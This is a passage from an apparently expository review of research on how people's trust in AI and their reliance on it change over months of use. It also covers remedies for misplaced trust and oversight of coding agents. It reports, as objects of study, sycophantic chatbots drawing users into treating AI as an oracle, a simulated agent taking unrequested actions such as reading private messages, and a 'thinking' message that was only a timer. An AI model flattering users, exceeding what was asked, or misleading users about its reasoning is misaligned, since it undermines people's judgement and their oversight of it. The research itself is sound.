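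Researchers can avoid both mistakes by comparing people with their own earlier answers, as Ehrhardt does when testing whether changes in trust predict later delegation. But this method cannot show how the answers of people who left the study would have changed. Someone who gave up on AI in the fourth month may well have lost interest in surveys about it too.

### A study whose members changed

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study, which surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Some participants left and others joined between surveys, so the sample went from 21 people to 36 and then to 23. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% to 96%.

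The number of daily AI users rose from 11 out of 21 people to 22 out of 23. This could happen without anyone changing their habits. If nine of the ten people who did not use AI daily left, and 11 new daily users joined, the third wave would have 22 daily users and one other person.

The surveys also included four mathematical problems. Accuracy fell from 95% on a simple percentage calculation to 48% on a problem that required finding the best solution under several constraints. On the hardest problem, the share of people who thought they were right exceeded the share who were right by about 35 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty in working with AI has shifted from producing solutions to checking them.

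That conclusion fits other evidence that people struggle to check AI's work, but this study supports it only weakly. Hümmer and colleagues put the question about belief only to people who had used ChatGPT on the problem, so the two shares may describe different people. They had no comparison group, ran no statistical tests, and describe their findings as exploratory.

### Nearly four years of prompts

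Old conversations let researchers study change without keeping people in a study for years. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts that 52 volunteers had written between December 2022 and August 2026. They looked for prompts that used AI as an oracle by asking it to settle a personal question with no objective answer. "Should I quit my job?" would count, but asking where to start thinking about the decision would not.

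Among the volunteers' personal questions, oracle-style prompts became more common over time, with a correlation of 0.80, which means the rise was fairly steady but not necessarily large. The volunteers had underestimated how often they used AI this way, and many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis.

These prompts show that people asked AI for decisions, a step towards deferral, but they don't show whether people followed the answers. Someone might ask whether to accept a job, feel disappointed when the AI says no, and realise that she wants it. Cheng and colleagues note that people have long used coin flips to discover their preferences in this way. The volunteers also had to have conversations to donate, so the study provides little evidence about people who tried a chatbot in 2023 and gave it up.

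The AI's behaviour may be part of the explanation. Cheng and colleagues analysed a separate longitudinal study of 1,015 people. Those who had talked to sycophantic AI, which tends to agree with and flatter its users, used it more as an oracle. A change in how a model responds could therefore change what people ask of it, even if their habits would otherwise have stayed the same.

### Automatic approval of an agent's actions

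The clearest sign of growing reliance on agents comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how often users let the agent run without approving each action. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is the work an agent does in response to one message. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets the two increases together as a sign that people get better at judging when to step in as their trust grows.

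The first increase could happen without any user changing their behaviour. Suppose a third of new users approve automatically in 40% of their sessions and the rest do so in 10%, for an average of 20%. If everyone in the second group stops using the agent, the average rises to 40%.

It would take less extreme losses if the groups differed more.

| | Share of new users | Sessions with automatic approval | Reach 750 sessions | Share of users at 750 sessions |
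|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen users | 20% | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Cautious users | 80% | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | | 20% for new users | | 40% at 750 sessions |

In this example, most people in both groups leave before their 750th session, but cautious users leave sooner. Again, no individual becomes more willing to approve automatically.

Anthropic's published data do not rule this out. Its graph covers all usage by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and each point averages everyone who reached that level of experience. New users who soon gave up therefore count towards the start of the curve but not the end. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before the report came out five months later must also have averaged about five sessions a day, so these people are very unlikely to have been typical newcomers.

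Anthropic says the gradual change suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". In the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed the settings to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. A person who always wanted fewer prompts might take a few weeks to learn how to turn them off.

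Anthropic could separate selection from change by looking at the first 50 sessions of only the people who reached 750. If those people had already approved automatically in 40% of their early sessions, selection would explain the whole rise. If they had started at 20%, their behavior must have changed, although the graph would still not show why.

### Individual users of Copilot hardly changed

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) made this kind of comparison for an older chatbot in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, which followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To focus on newcomers, they excluded anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months.

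Over those six months, simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%. People learning to hand over more demanding work seems to explain only part of this shift, because individuals changed much less than usage as a whole. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, while the change across the whole population was about three times as large. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large.

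People who later became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. The overall trend arose mostly because new users differed from earlier ones. Selection effects can therefore come from who joins as well as who leaves.

Hicke and Tomlinson's study shows that comparing experienced users with new ones can greatly exaggerate how much people change. It does not show that selection explains Anthropic's figures. Hicke and Tomlinson measured message complexity and task type, not trust or approval, and people could delegate less to a chatbot in 2024 than they can to an agent. A user may keep the same writing habits for years but turn off permission prompts after a week.

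Larger samples solve this problem only if they follow individuals over time. A later report from Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions per person. Selection could also affect Anthropic's finding that business users of its newer automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes, because the programmers who adopted that mode may already have been the most productive.

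### What more interruptions might mean

Selection could also explain the rise in interruptions, as could the way approval works. Someone who approves each action by hand can stop the agent by refusing one, but once she turns on automatic approval, she has to interrupt it. Some of the rise may therefore come from users interrupting where they would previously have refused an action.

Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, which leave more time for something to go wrong. A user who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt nearly 10% if the turns became twice as long, even if she watched no more closely. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, which counts against this explanation unless very experienced users differ from the rest.

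More frequent interruptions improve oversight only if users stop the agent at the right moments. Anthropic's interruption rates do not measure how many interruptions prevented a mistake, how many stopped sound work, or how many mistakes users let pass.

### Comparing the studies

The table compares the length of these studies, the people in them and what each one tracked.

| Study | Length | People | What it tracked | Same people throughout? |
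|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Three sessions in a week | 201 online participants | Trust ratings and use of advice | Yes |
| Journal of Management Studies | Three sessions | Participants in six studies, including full-time employees | Estimates before and after advice | Yes |
| IWM | Ten months | 1,007 Americans, falling to 434 | Trust and willingness to delegate | Yes, apart from those who left |
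| Hümmer and colleagues | Six months | 21, 36 and 23 students and staff | Reported use, confidence and accuracy | Only in part |
| Cheng and colleagues | Nearly four years | 52 volunteers | Requests for judgements and decisions | Yes, through their own records |
| Hicke and Tomlinson | Six months | 11,905 Copilot users | Kinds of task and complexity of messages | Yes |
| Anthropic | Up to five months | Claude Code users | Automatic approval and interruptions | No |

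None of the longer studies measured the same people's trust and reliance along with the accuracy of the AI they used. Without all three measures, researchers can describe how much people used or trusted an AI, but not whether their trust became better calibrated.

### When the AI changes during the study

In the house search, the researchers controlled what the advisor did, but over months of ordinary use, developers can replace the model at any time. The Tübingen panel rated their "favourite" AI, which might be a different product or a new version by the next survey. Updates to coding agents cause the same problem in the study of code reviewers on GitHub.

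A change in trust means little unless we know whether the AI's accuracy also changed. Suppose a user's trust score, read as the percentage of answers she expects to be right, rises from 75 to 85 during a project. She now trusts the AI too much if it is still right 75% of the time, but too little if a new version is right 95% of the time.

Researchers can partly separate the effects of experience from those of changes in the AI by having people start at different times. In this example, trust among people who start in January rises from 50 to 70 by June.

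| | Trust in January | Trust in June |
|---|---|---|
| People who start in January | 50 | 70 |
| People who start in June, if experience caused the rise | – | 50 |
| People who start in June, if a new model caused the rise | – | 70 |

A figure of 60 among the June starters would suggest that both contributed. Researchers should assign start dates at random, since people who choose to wait may already be warier of AI. Other events, such as a scandal in the news, could also affect the June figure, so the comparison does not prove that the model was responsible.

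*The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) recommends occasional tests without AI, or with a fixed model, to distinguish changes in people from changes in the AI. For example, the charity employee could sort a small set of donors by hand every few weeks. If her reports improve while her own sorting gets worse, the AI may have improved enough to hide her loss of skill. A fixed model makes comparisons easier, but after a year she might distrust it only because she uses a better one at home.

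### Why surveys and usage logs can disagree

Surveys can show falling willingness to delegate to AI while usage logs show growing reliance on it. Both can be accurate, partly because they often cover different work. In the Tübingen panel, willingness fell mainly for personal tasks, whereas people use Claude Code mostly for software.

Logs also contain no new data on people who stop using a product, but surveys can still include them. Suppose 100 people each give an AI ten tasks a week and rate their trust in it at 60 out of 100. Half have a bad experience, lower their trust to 20 and stop using it. The other half keep their trust at 60 and double their use. A survey of all 100 would show average trust falling from 60 to 40, while logs of active users would show weekly tasks per person doubling from ten to 20. Total use would stay at 1,000 tasks a week.

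People may also keep using an AI they don't trust. For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate students in 2025, 35 of whom used language models. Many worried about errors or losing their skills, but thought they would fall behind colleagues if they stopped. When a model's output disappointed them, they typically found a way to limit the risk, such as checking the output or not using the model for certain tasks, and then found a reason to continue. A log would record their continued use but not their doubts or any checks they made elsewhere. Because the interviews took place at one point in time, they are better evidence of how distrust and use can coexist than of how either changes.

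How people intend to use AI can change within a single session without a matching change in their trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that people would choose a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, while their trust showed no such trend. The researchers could not tell whether the odds rose because people had learned the task, become more comfortable with AI or grown tired.

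Surveys can also mislead, because people may not know how they use AI, as the volunteers who donated their prompts discovered. Surveys that ask different questions can seem to contradict one another. Gallup found that Americans were less likely in 2026 than in 2023 to say AI is worse than people at driving or giving financial advice. But someone can think AI has become better at financial advice and still be less willing to tell it about her debts.

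People's willingness to tell an AI about themselves may also depend on the setting. In *Tailored to you*, participants volunteered more about themselves as the sessions went on, and found the chatbot increasingly competent and useful. Members of the Tübingen panel, however, said they had become less willing to disclose information. Talking to a particular chatbot in a study is different from answering a question about AI in one's own life, so these results can both be true.

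### Measuring the effects of repeated exposure

Researchers have begun to propose better ways to measure how months of AI use affect people. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares randomised trials, field studies and simulations of users. Trials are best at establishing causes, but participants drop out and may behave differently when they know researchers are recording their conversations. Field studies can observe people using AI for their own purposes. Simulated users never drop out, but simulating them reliably would require knowing how real people change.

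Mitchell and colleagues also want researchers to estimate people's states of mind from their conversations, instead of using only questionnaires. Researchers could then measure these states at every step of a long task without interrupting it. But they warn that such estimates are weak approximations unless properly validated. For example, a user who stops asking an AI for its sources may now trust it, or she may be looking up the sources herself.

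A randomized trial can establish the effects only of what researchers assign at random. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this may be because people who were already struggling turned to it more.

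The same paper recommends measuring people before they start and repeatedly afterwards, with separate measures of the AI's behaviour, how people use it and the results for them. In the charity project, these would be the AI's error rate, how often the employee checks its work, and whether her final plan is sound. To judge whether she remains in control, researchers could also ask whether she understood what each recommendation was for, considered real alternatives and felt able to reject it, since they couldn't learn any of this from a record of what she accepted.

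A study also has to last long enough for people to settle into using the AI. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites Karapanos and colleagues, who found that people first explore a new technology, then build it into their routines, and may eventually see it as part of who they are. Three sessions in a week may capture only the exploration stage. The paper also cites evidence, including a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues of AI use among cancer specialists, that long-term consequences can differ from the benefits and concerns people report early on.

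## Ways to keep trust in line with reliability

Researchers have tested most remedies for misplaced trust in sessions of about an hour or less, usually on tasks that don't depend on one another. Extended work brings problems that rarely arise in these sessions, such as repetitive prompts, errors that spread and results that arrive months later. According to *Show me the evidence* (2026), most remedies either encourage people to weigh the evidence themselves or help them understand how reliable the AI is. A remedy that does one may not do the other.

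| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations matched to the user's trust | Trust that is very high or very low | 30 separate questions |
| Links between claims and evidence | Errors that are hard to see | Two editing tasks |
| Clarifying questions from the AI | Misunderstood preferences | Three separate decisions |
| Asking for the person's view first | Deferral | Mostly separate questions |
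| A case for both options | One-sided arguments | Separate questions |
| Checks on plans or stages | Too many prompts, and errors that spread | Tasks with several steps |
| Feedback on outcomes | Errors that people never discover | Short series of questions |

People who check less because their trust is warranted need no remedy.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested an assistant that changes what it shows according to the user's latest trust rating. Each participant answered 30 questions in a single-answer test, in which the AI also stated its confidence. After each question, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Laypeople chose between two answers to school science questions, while doctors diagnosed fictional patients from their symptoms. The researchers simulated the AI to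 control its accuracy, which was 71% in the main version and 64% in an overconfident one.

Doctors who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis that differed from their own, doctors accepted it 26% of the time if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. When the AI was right and they had been wrong, doctors with low trust rejected its diagnosis 68% of the time, compared with 40% for the others.

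The assistant therefore tried to counteract both extremes. If the last rating was 4 or lower, it added three or four sentences supporting its answer. If the rating was 9 or 10, it added one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong, such as symptoms that could also fit another illness.

| | Low trust, supporting explanation | High trust, counter-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Type of error targeted | Underreliance fell by 13% to 31% | Overreliance fell by 10% to 23% |
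| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell by 9% to 38% | Fell by 19% to 36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10% to 19% | Rose by 8% to 20% |

*Changes compared with an assistant that never adapted, at moments of low or high trust; the ranges cover three versions of the experiment*

The 38% reduction is the best of three results and applies only to moments of low trust. Total inappropriate reliance is the sum of two error rates, so the figure does not mean that 38% of decisions improved. The groups at these moments may also have differed, because an explanation can change a person's next trust rating and so affect who counts as having low trust later in the session.

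Showing explanations every time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations lowered doctors' accuracy, and in the overconfident version, constant counter-explanations left people with high trust worse off than no explanations. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may look less closely at counter-explanations that always appear. If so, an adaptive assistant could become less effective in a long project, where a user whose trust stays high would see counter-explanations at almost every step.

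The researchers also tested pauses without any explanation. Making people with high trust wait ten seconds before their final decision reduced overreliance. For people with low trust, a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, which may account for part of their effect. Pauses take little time over 30 questions, but ten seconds before each of 200 approvals adds up to 33 minutes, and users who expect the pause can look at their phones instead of thinking about the decision.

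A smaller test used a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, with 30 people in each group. At moments of low or high trust, accuracy was 68% with the adaptive assistant and 58% without it. This makes it less likely that the results depended on the simulated AI, although the model was small even for its time.

### What the assistant would need in longer work

The assistant relied on people rating their trust after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried five ways of estimating trust from the record of answers, but the estimates matched people's ratings only moderately (correlations of 0.25 to 0.51) and often missed moments of very high or low trust. In a project with hundreds of steps, people might start giving ratings without much thought. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which people doing extended work often can't.

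Another problem is that high trust may be justified. For example, counter-explanations might lead a user who accepts every answer to a series of two-choice questions to reject one wrong answer in five, but also one right answer in 50.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers out of 100 without counter-explanations | With them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 74.6 |
| 95% | 95 | 94.1 |

With these numbers, counter-explanations do more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 91% of the time. An assistant that considers only the user's trust would still show them. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing trust with the AI's reliability, but this requires knowing how reliable the AI is on the current task.

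### Lower trust without less reliance

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make errors in an AI's answers easier to see. The system splits an answer into separate claims and matches each one to evidence in the source papers. It marks claims the papers don't support and lists relevant claims the answer left out. The researchers compared it with an ordinary interface that linked answers to passages in the papers.

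The 26 participants were NASA scientists and engineers. They each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one in each interface. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of the papers against possible criticism. Participants had about 20 minutes per task.

Participants' average trust in the AI was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail, compared with 4.22 with the ordinary interface. But they kept about the same amount of the AI's text with both. On a scale where 1 means someone changed nothing, the averages were 0.75 and 0.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use.

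Time pressure may explain part of the gap between trust and behaviour. More than half of the participants mentioned it, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The system was also slow to respond. Someone who has learned to doubt a draft but has no time to check it may leave it unchanged because she doesn't know what to fix.

However, the measure of reliance could have missed useful changes. It counted how many words people altered, so correcting one false figure in a 300-word draft would barely affect the score, while rewriting a sound paragraph would lower it a lot. A participant could also check every claim, find nothing wrong and rightly leave the draft as it was. So although the study found no measurable change in how much people edited, PaperTrail may still have improved their work.

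The PaperTrail result shows that questionnaires alone can mislead researchers about whether a remedy works. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that PaperTrail made people more cautious, and would have missed that they edited no more than before. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a similar mismatch among radiologists, who rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice.

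### When clarifying questions reduce scrutiny

An AI system can ask about a user's preferences before it answers, which should prevent misunderstandings. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the way people read the answer. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions for each decision.

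Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, a participant might need the lock installed within a week and tell the AI that she would rather install it herself. The AI would then recommend a lock that she could install herself but that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
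| Accepted a correct response unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed response unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the error in a flawed response | 38% | 30% |

People accepted more correct responses and more flawed ones, by similar amounts. The evidence that they noticed fewer errors is weaker, because the difference in how often they described the error was not statistically significant.

Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, since the questions made the recommendations fit people's preferences better. People may also have read the responses more quickly because they had already thought about the options. But among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a response unchanged when its error was in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. They may have felt that those parts were settled, or liked seeing their own choice in the text. Zheng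 and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, although people who had answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check. A trust questionnaire would not have detected the change in behaviour here, whereas with PaperTrail it showed a change in trust without a matching change in behaviour.

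The result matters for agents that ask about unclear choices before starting a long task. These questions can still prevent serious misunderstandings, but users may then look less closely at the parts they have discussed. Zheng and colleagues suggest that developers have the system run extra checks on those parts, show users which requirements it has verified, and remind users to compare the answer with their requirements. The researchers did not test these ideas.

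### Asking for the person's view first

A system could ask the user what she thinks before giving its own view. This should help her notice that there is a choice to make and give her a reason to question the AI if it disagrees. In the coin-flip trial with the farm data, people who took a side first followed the agent somewhat less often, though they had not been assigned to take a side.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice only partly protects them from adopting its mistakes. Everyone in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments answered first, yet doctors with high trust still switched from their own diagnosis to the AI's in about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong. Time pressure may weaken this protection further. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology judgements shifted towards an AI system's predictions, and they shifted more under time pressure.

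The added time depends on how much independent judgment the system asks for. Writing one sentence before each of the four choices in the farm trial might add five minutes to an hour's analysis, but a complete independent analysis could double the time. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) argues that research on independent appraisal does not justify adding friction to every workflow, because it takes effort and can lead people to reject useful help.

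The request can also become routine. A user who must fill in a box before every answer may type anything to get past it, or guess what the AI will say, as people may have learned to do in the credit-rating studies. It would make more sense to ask only about choices that could change the result. For the charity employee, that could mean asking how she would define a lapsed donor, but not how she would label the chart.

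### Presenting the best case for both options

If the agent in the farm trial had argued equally well for both options, analysts might have seen that the data could not settle the choice. This is the main expected benefit of arguing both sides, but the trial did not test it.

The closest evidence comes from questions with right answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, got 38.3% of the questions where the AI was least confident right, compared with 28.4% for people without help. That was only slightly better than the AI alone, which got 37.7% right. The AI's confidence was also similar for right and wrong answers, so a system that shows a second option only when the AI's confidence is low would miss many errors.

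An argument for a second option also takes effort to read. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors who saw several possible treatments for sepsis sometimes found them confusing. One wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Most people need about a minute to read a 200-word argument, so an agent that adds one to each of four important choices takes up little of their time, but doing so 50 times adds nearly an hour.

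If an AI argues for two options, users might learn over time that it lists its preferred one first and stop reading after that. The developer could randomise the order, but the AI could still make a weak case for the other option. Two polished arguments would also mislead users when one answer is wrong, so this method suits judgement calls better than factual questions.

### Reviewing plans and stages instead of single actions

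Reviewing whole plans should reduce the number of approval prompts, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But after approving a plan, users still have to decide when to check the agent's work.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the expected time to a correct result. A simplified version shows the trade-off between time spent checking and time spent redoing work. An agent takes two minutes for each of ten steps, and each step has a 95% chance of being right. A check takes the user one minute and reveals any error. If there is one, the agent redoes everything since the last check.

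| When the user checks | Expected total time | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 31.6 minutes | 10.5 minutes |
| After every two steps | 27.7 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| After every five steps | 28.4 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Only at the end | 35.1 minutes | 1.7 minutes |

Checking every five steps instead of every two adds less than a minute to the total time and halves the time the user spends. In practice, checking five steps would probably take longer than checking one, and people miss errors.

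Zhou and colleagues tested their approach with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on linked steps, but the comparison does not show whether people would keep checking carefully over weeks.

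Prompts can direct people's attention to particular parts of a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The plans for three of the tasks had a planted error. Some participants had to identify an assumption behind a step, some had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

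People prompted to look for assumptions overrelied significantly less than those prompted to consider what-if questions, but not significantly less than the control group. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants rated the combination of both prompts most helpful, although it did not significantly reduce overreliance. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that such prompts work and gives another reason not to judge them by users' ratings.

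Users can also decide in advance by setting rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, another was asked to approve only those an AI reviewer passed on, and a third first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

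The people who set rules saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but blocked only 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who were asked about every action. They did not save a significant amount of time once Yan included the time they spent setting the rules. Most of their rules (114 of 140) only required the agent to ask, and when it asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Both groups felt equally in control.

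Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules, so the groups may have differed. Setting a rule may also have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, as answering a clarifying question might, but the experiment did not test this. Approving plans could have the same effect. A user who has approved 40 similar plans may skim the next one, then treat her approval as a reason not to look at the results.

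### Feedback on results that arrive late

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people's reliance on the AI matched its record only when they learned the correct answers. Telling people the outcomes should therefore help those who can't spot errors themselves. But in extended work, the outcomes may come too late to prevent much harm.

Suppose the charity employee uses an AI to classify 40 donors a week and learns six weeks later whether each classification was right. If an update lowers the AI's accuracy from 95% to 75%, it will classify 240 donors before the employee sees the first result from the updated version, making about 48 more errors than it would have at 95%.

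She could get earlier feedback by checking a random sample. If she checks five classifications a week, she has a 94% chance of finding at least one error within two weeks of the change. But she would have had a 40% chance even at the old error rate, so a single error doesn't prove a decline. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 50 minutes a week. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* similarly suggests checking assumptions and the quality of evidence early when the final outcome is far off.

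People may not act on the feedback they get. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes cases in which feedback does not change people's stated beliefs, changes them too little, or changes them without changing reliance. It suggests testing running summaries of the AI's performance, and prompts to reflect on them. A summary that listed errors by type of donor could help the employee by showing her where to check more. A weekly message that the AI was 95% accurate would soon be easy to ignore, and could hide a type of donor that the AI nearly always gets wrong.

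### Is adapting to trust a form of steering?

McGrath and colleagues present their framework as a way to support the "active management of trust". Critics could reasonably ask who manages that trust. An adaptive assistant shows different arguments to people who ask the same question, to change how they respond. A company could use the same estimate of trust to get customers to accept more advice, or to protect itself. Srinivasan and Thomason note that a company making an assistant for doctors might worry more about overreliance than underreliance, because it could be liable for the results. The doctors' patients might want a different balance.

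Srinivasan and Thomason reply that they want to help people notice when trust is getting in the way of their reasoning, not push them towards a particular answer. They reject misrepresenting what the AI believes and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. One could add that no display is neutral, since a fixed explanation also affects what people accept.

This reply is convincing for some versions of the assistant but not others. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the traditional view that trust is appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the AI gives a doctor a true reason why its diagnosis might be wrong, the reason helps her judge the diagnosis and can bring her trust closer to what the AI deserves. The "thinking" message in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment does not meet this standard. The AI did no extra reasoning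 during those ten seconds, so any trust the message produced would have rested on a false belief.

A useful practical test is whether a method would still work if the user were told about it. A developer could tell a user, "You have accepted the last 20 answers, so here is a reason to doubt this one", and the reason would be just as informative. Telling her that the thinking message was only a timer would defeat its purpose. Users could also have the option to turn the adaptation off or see the arguments it left out, although nobody has shown that the benefits would remain if they did.
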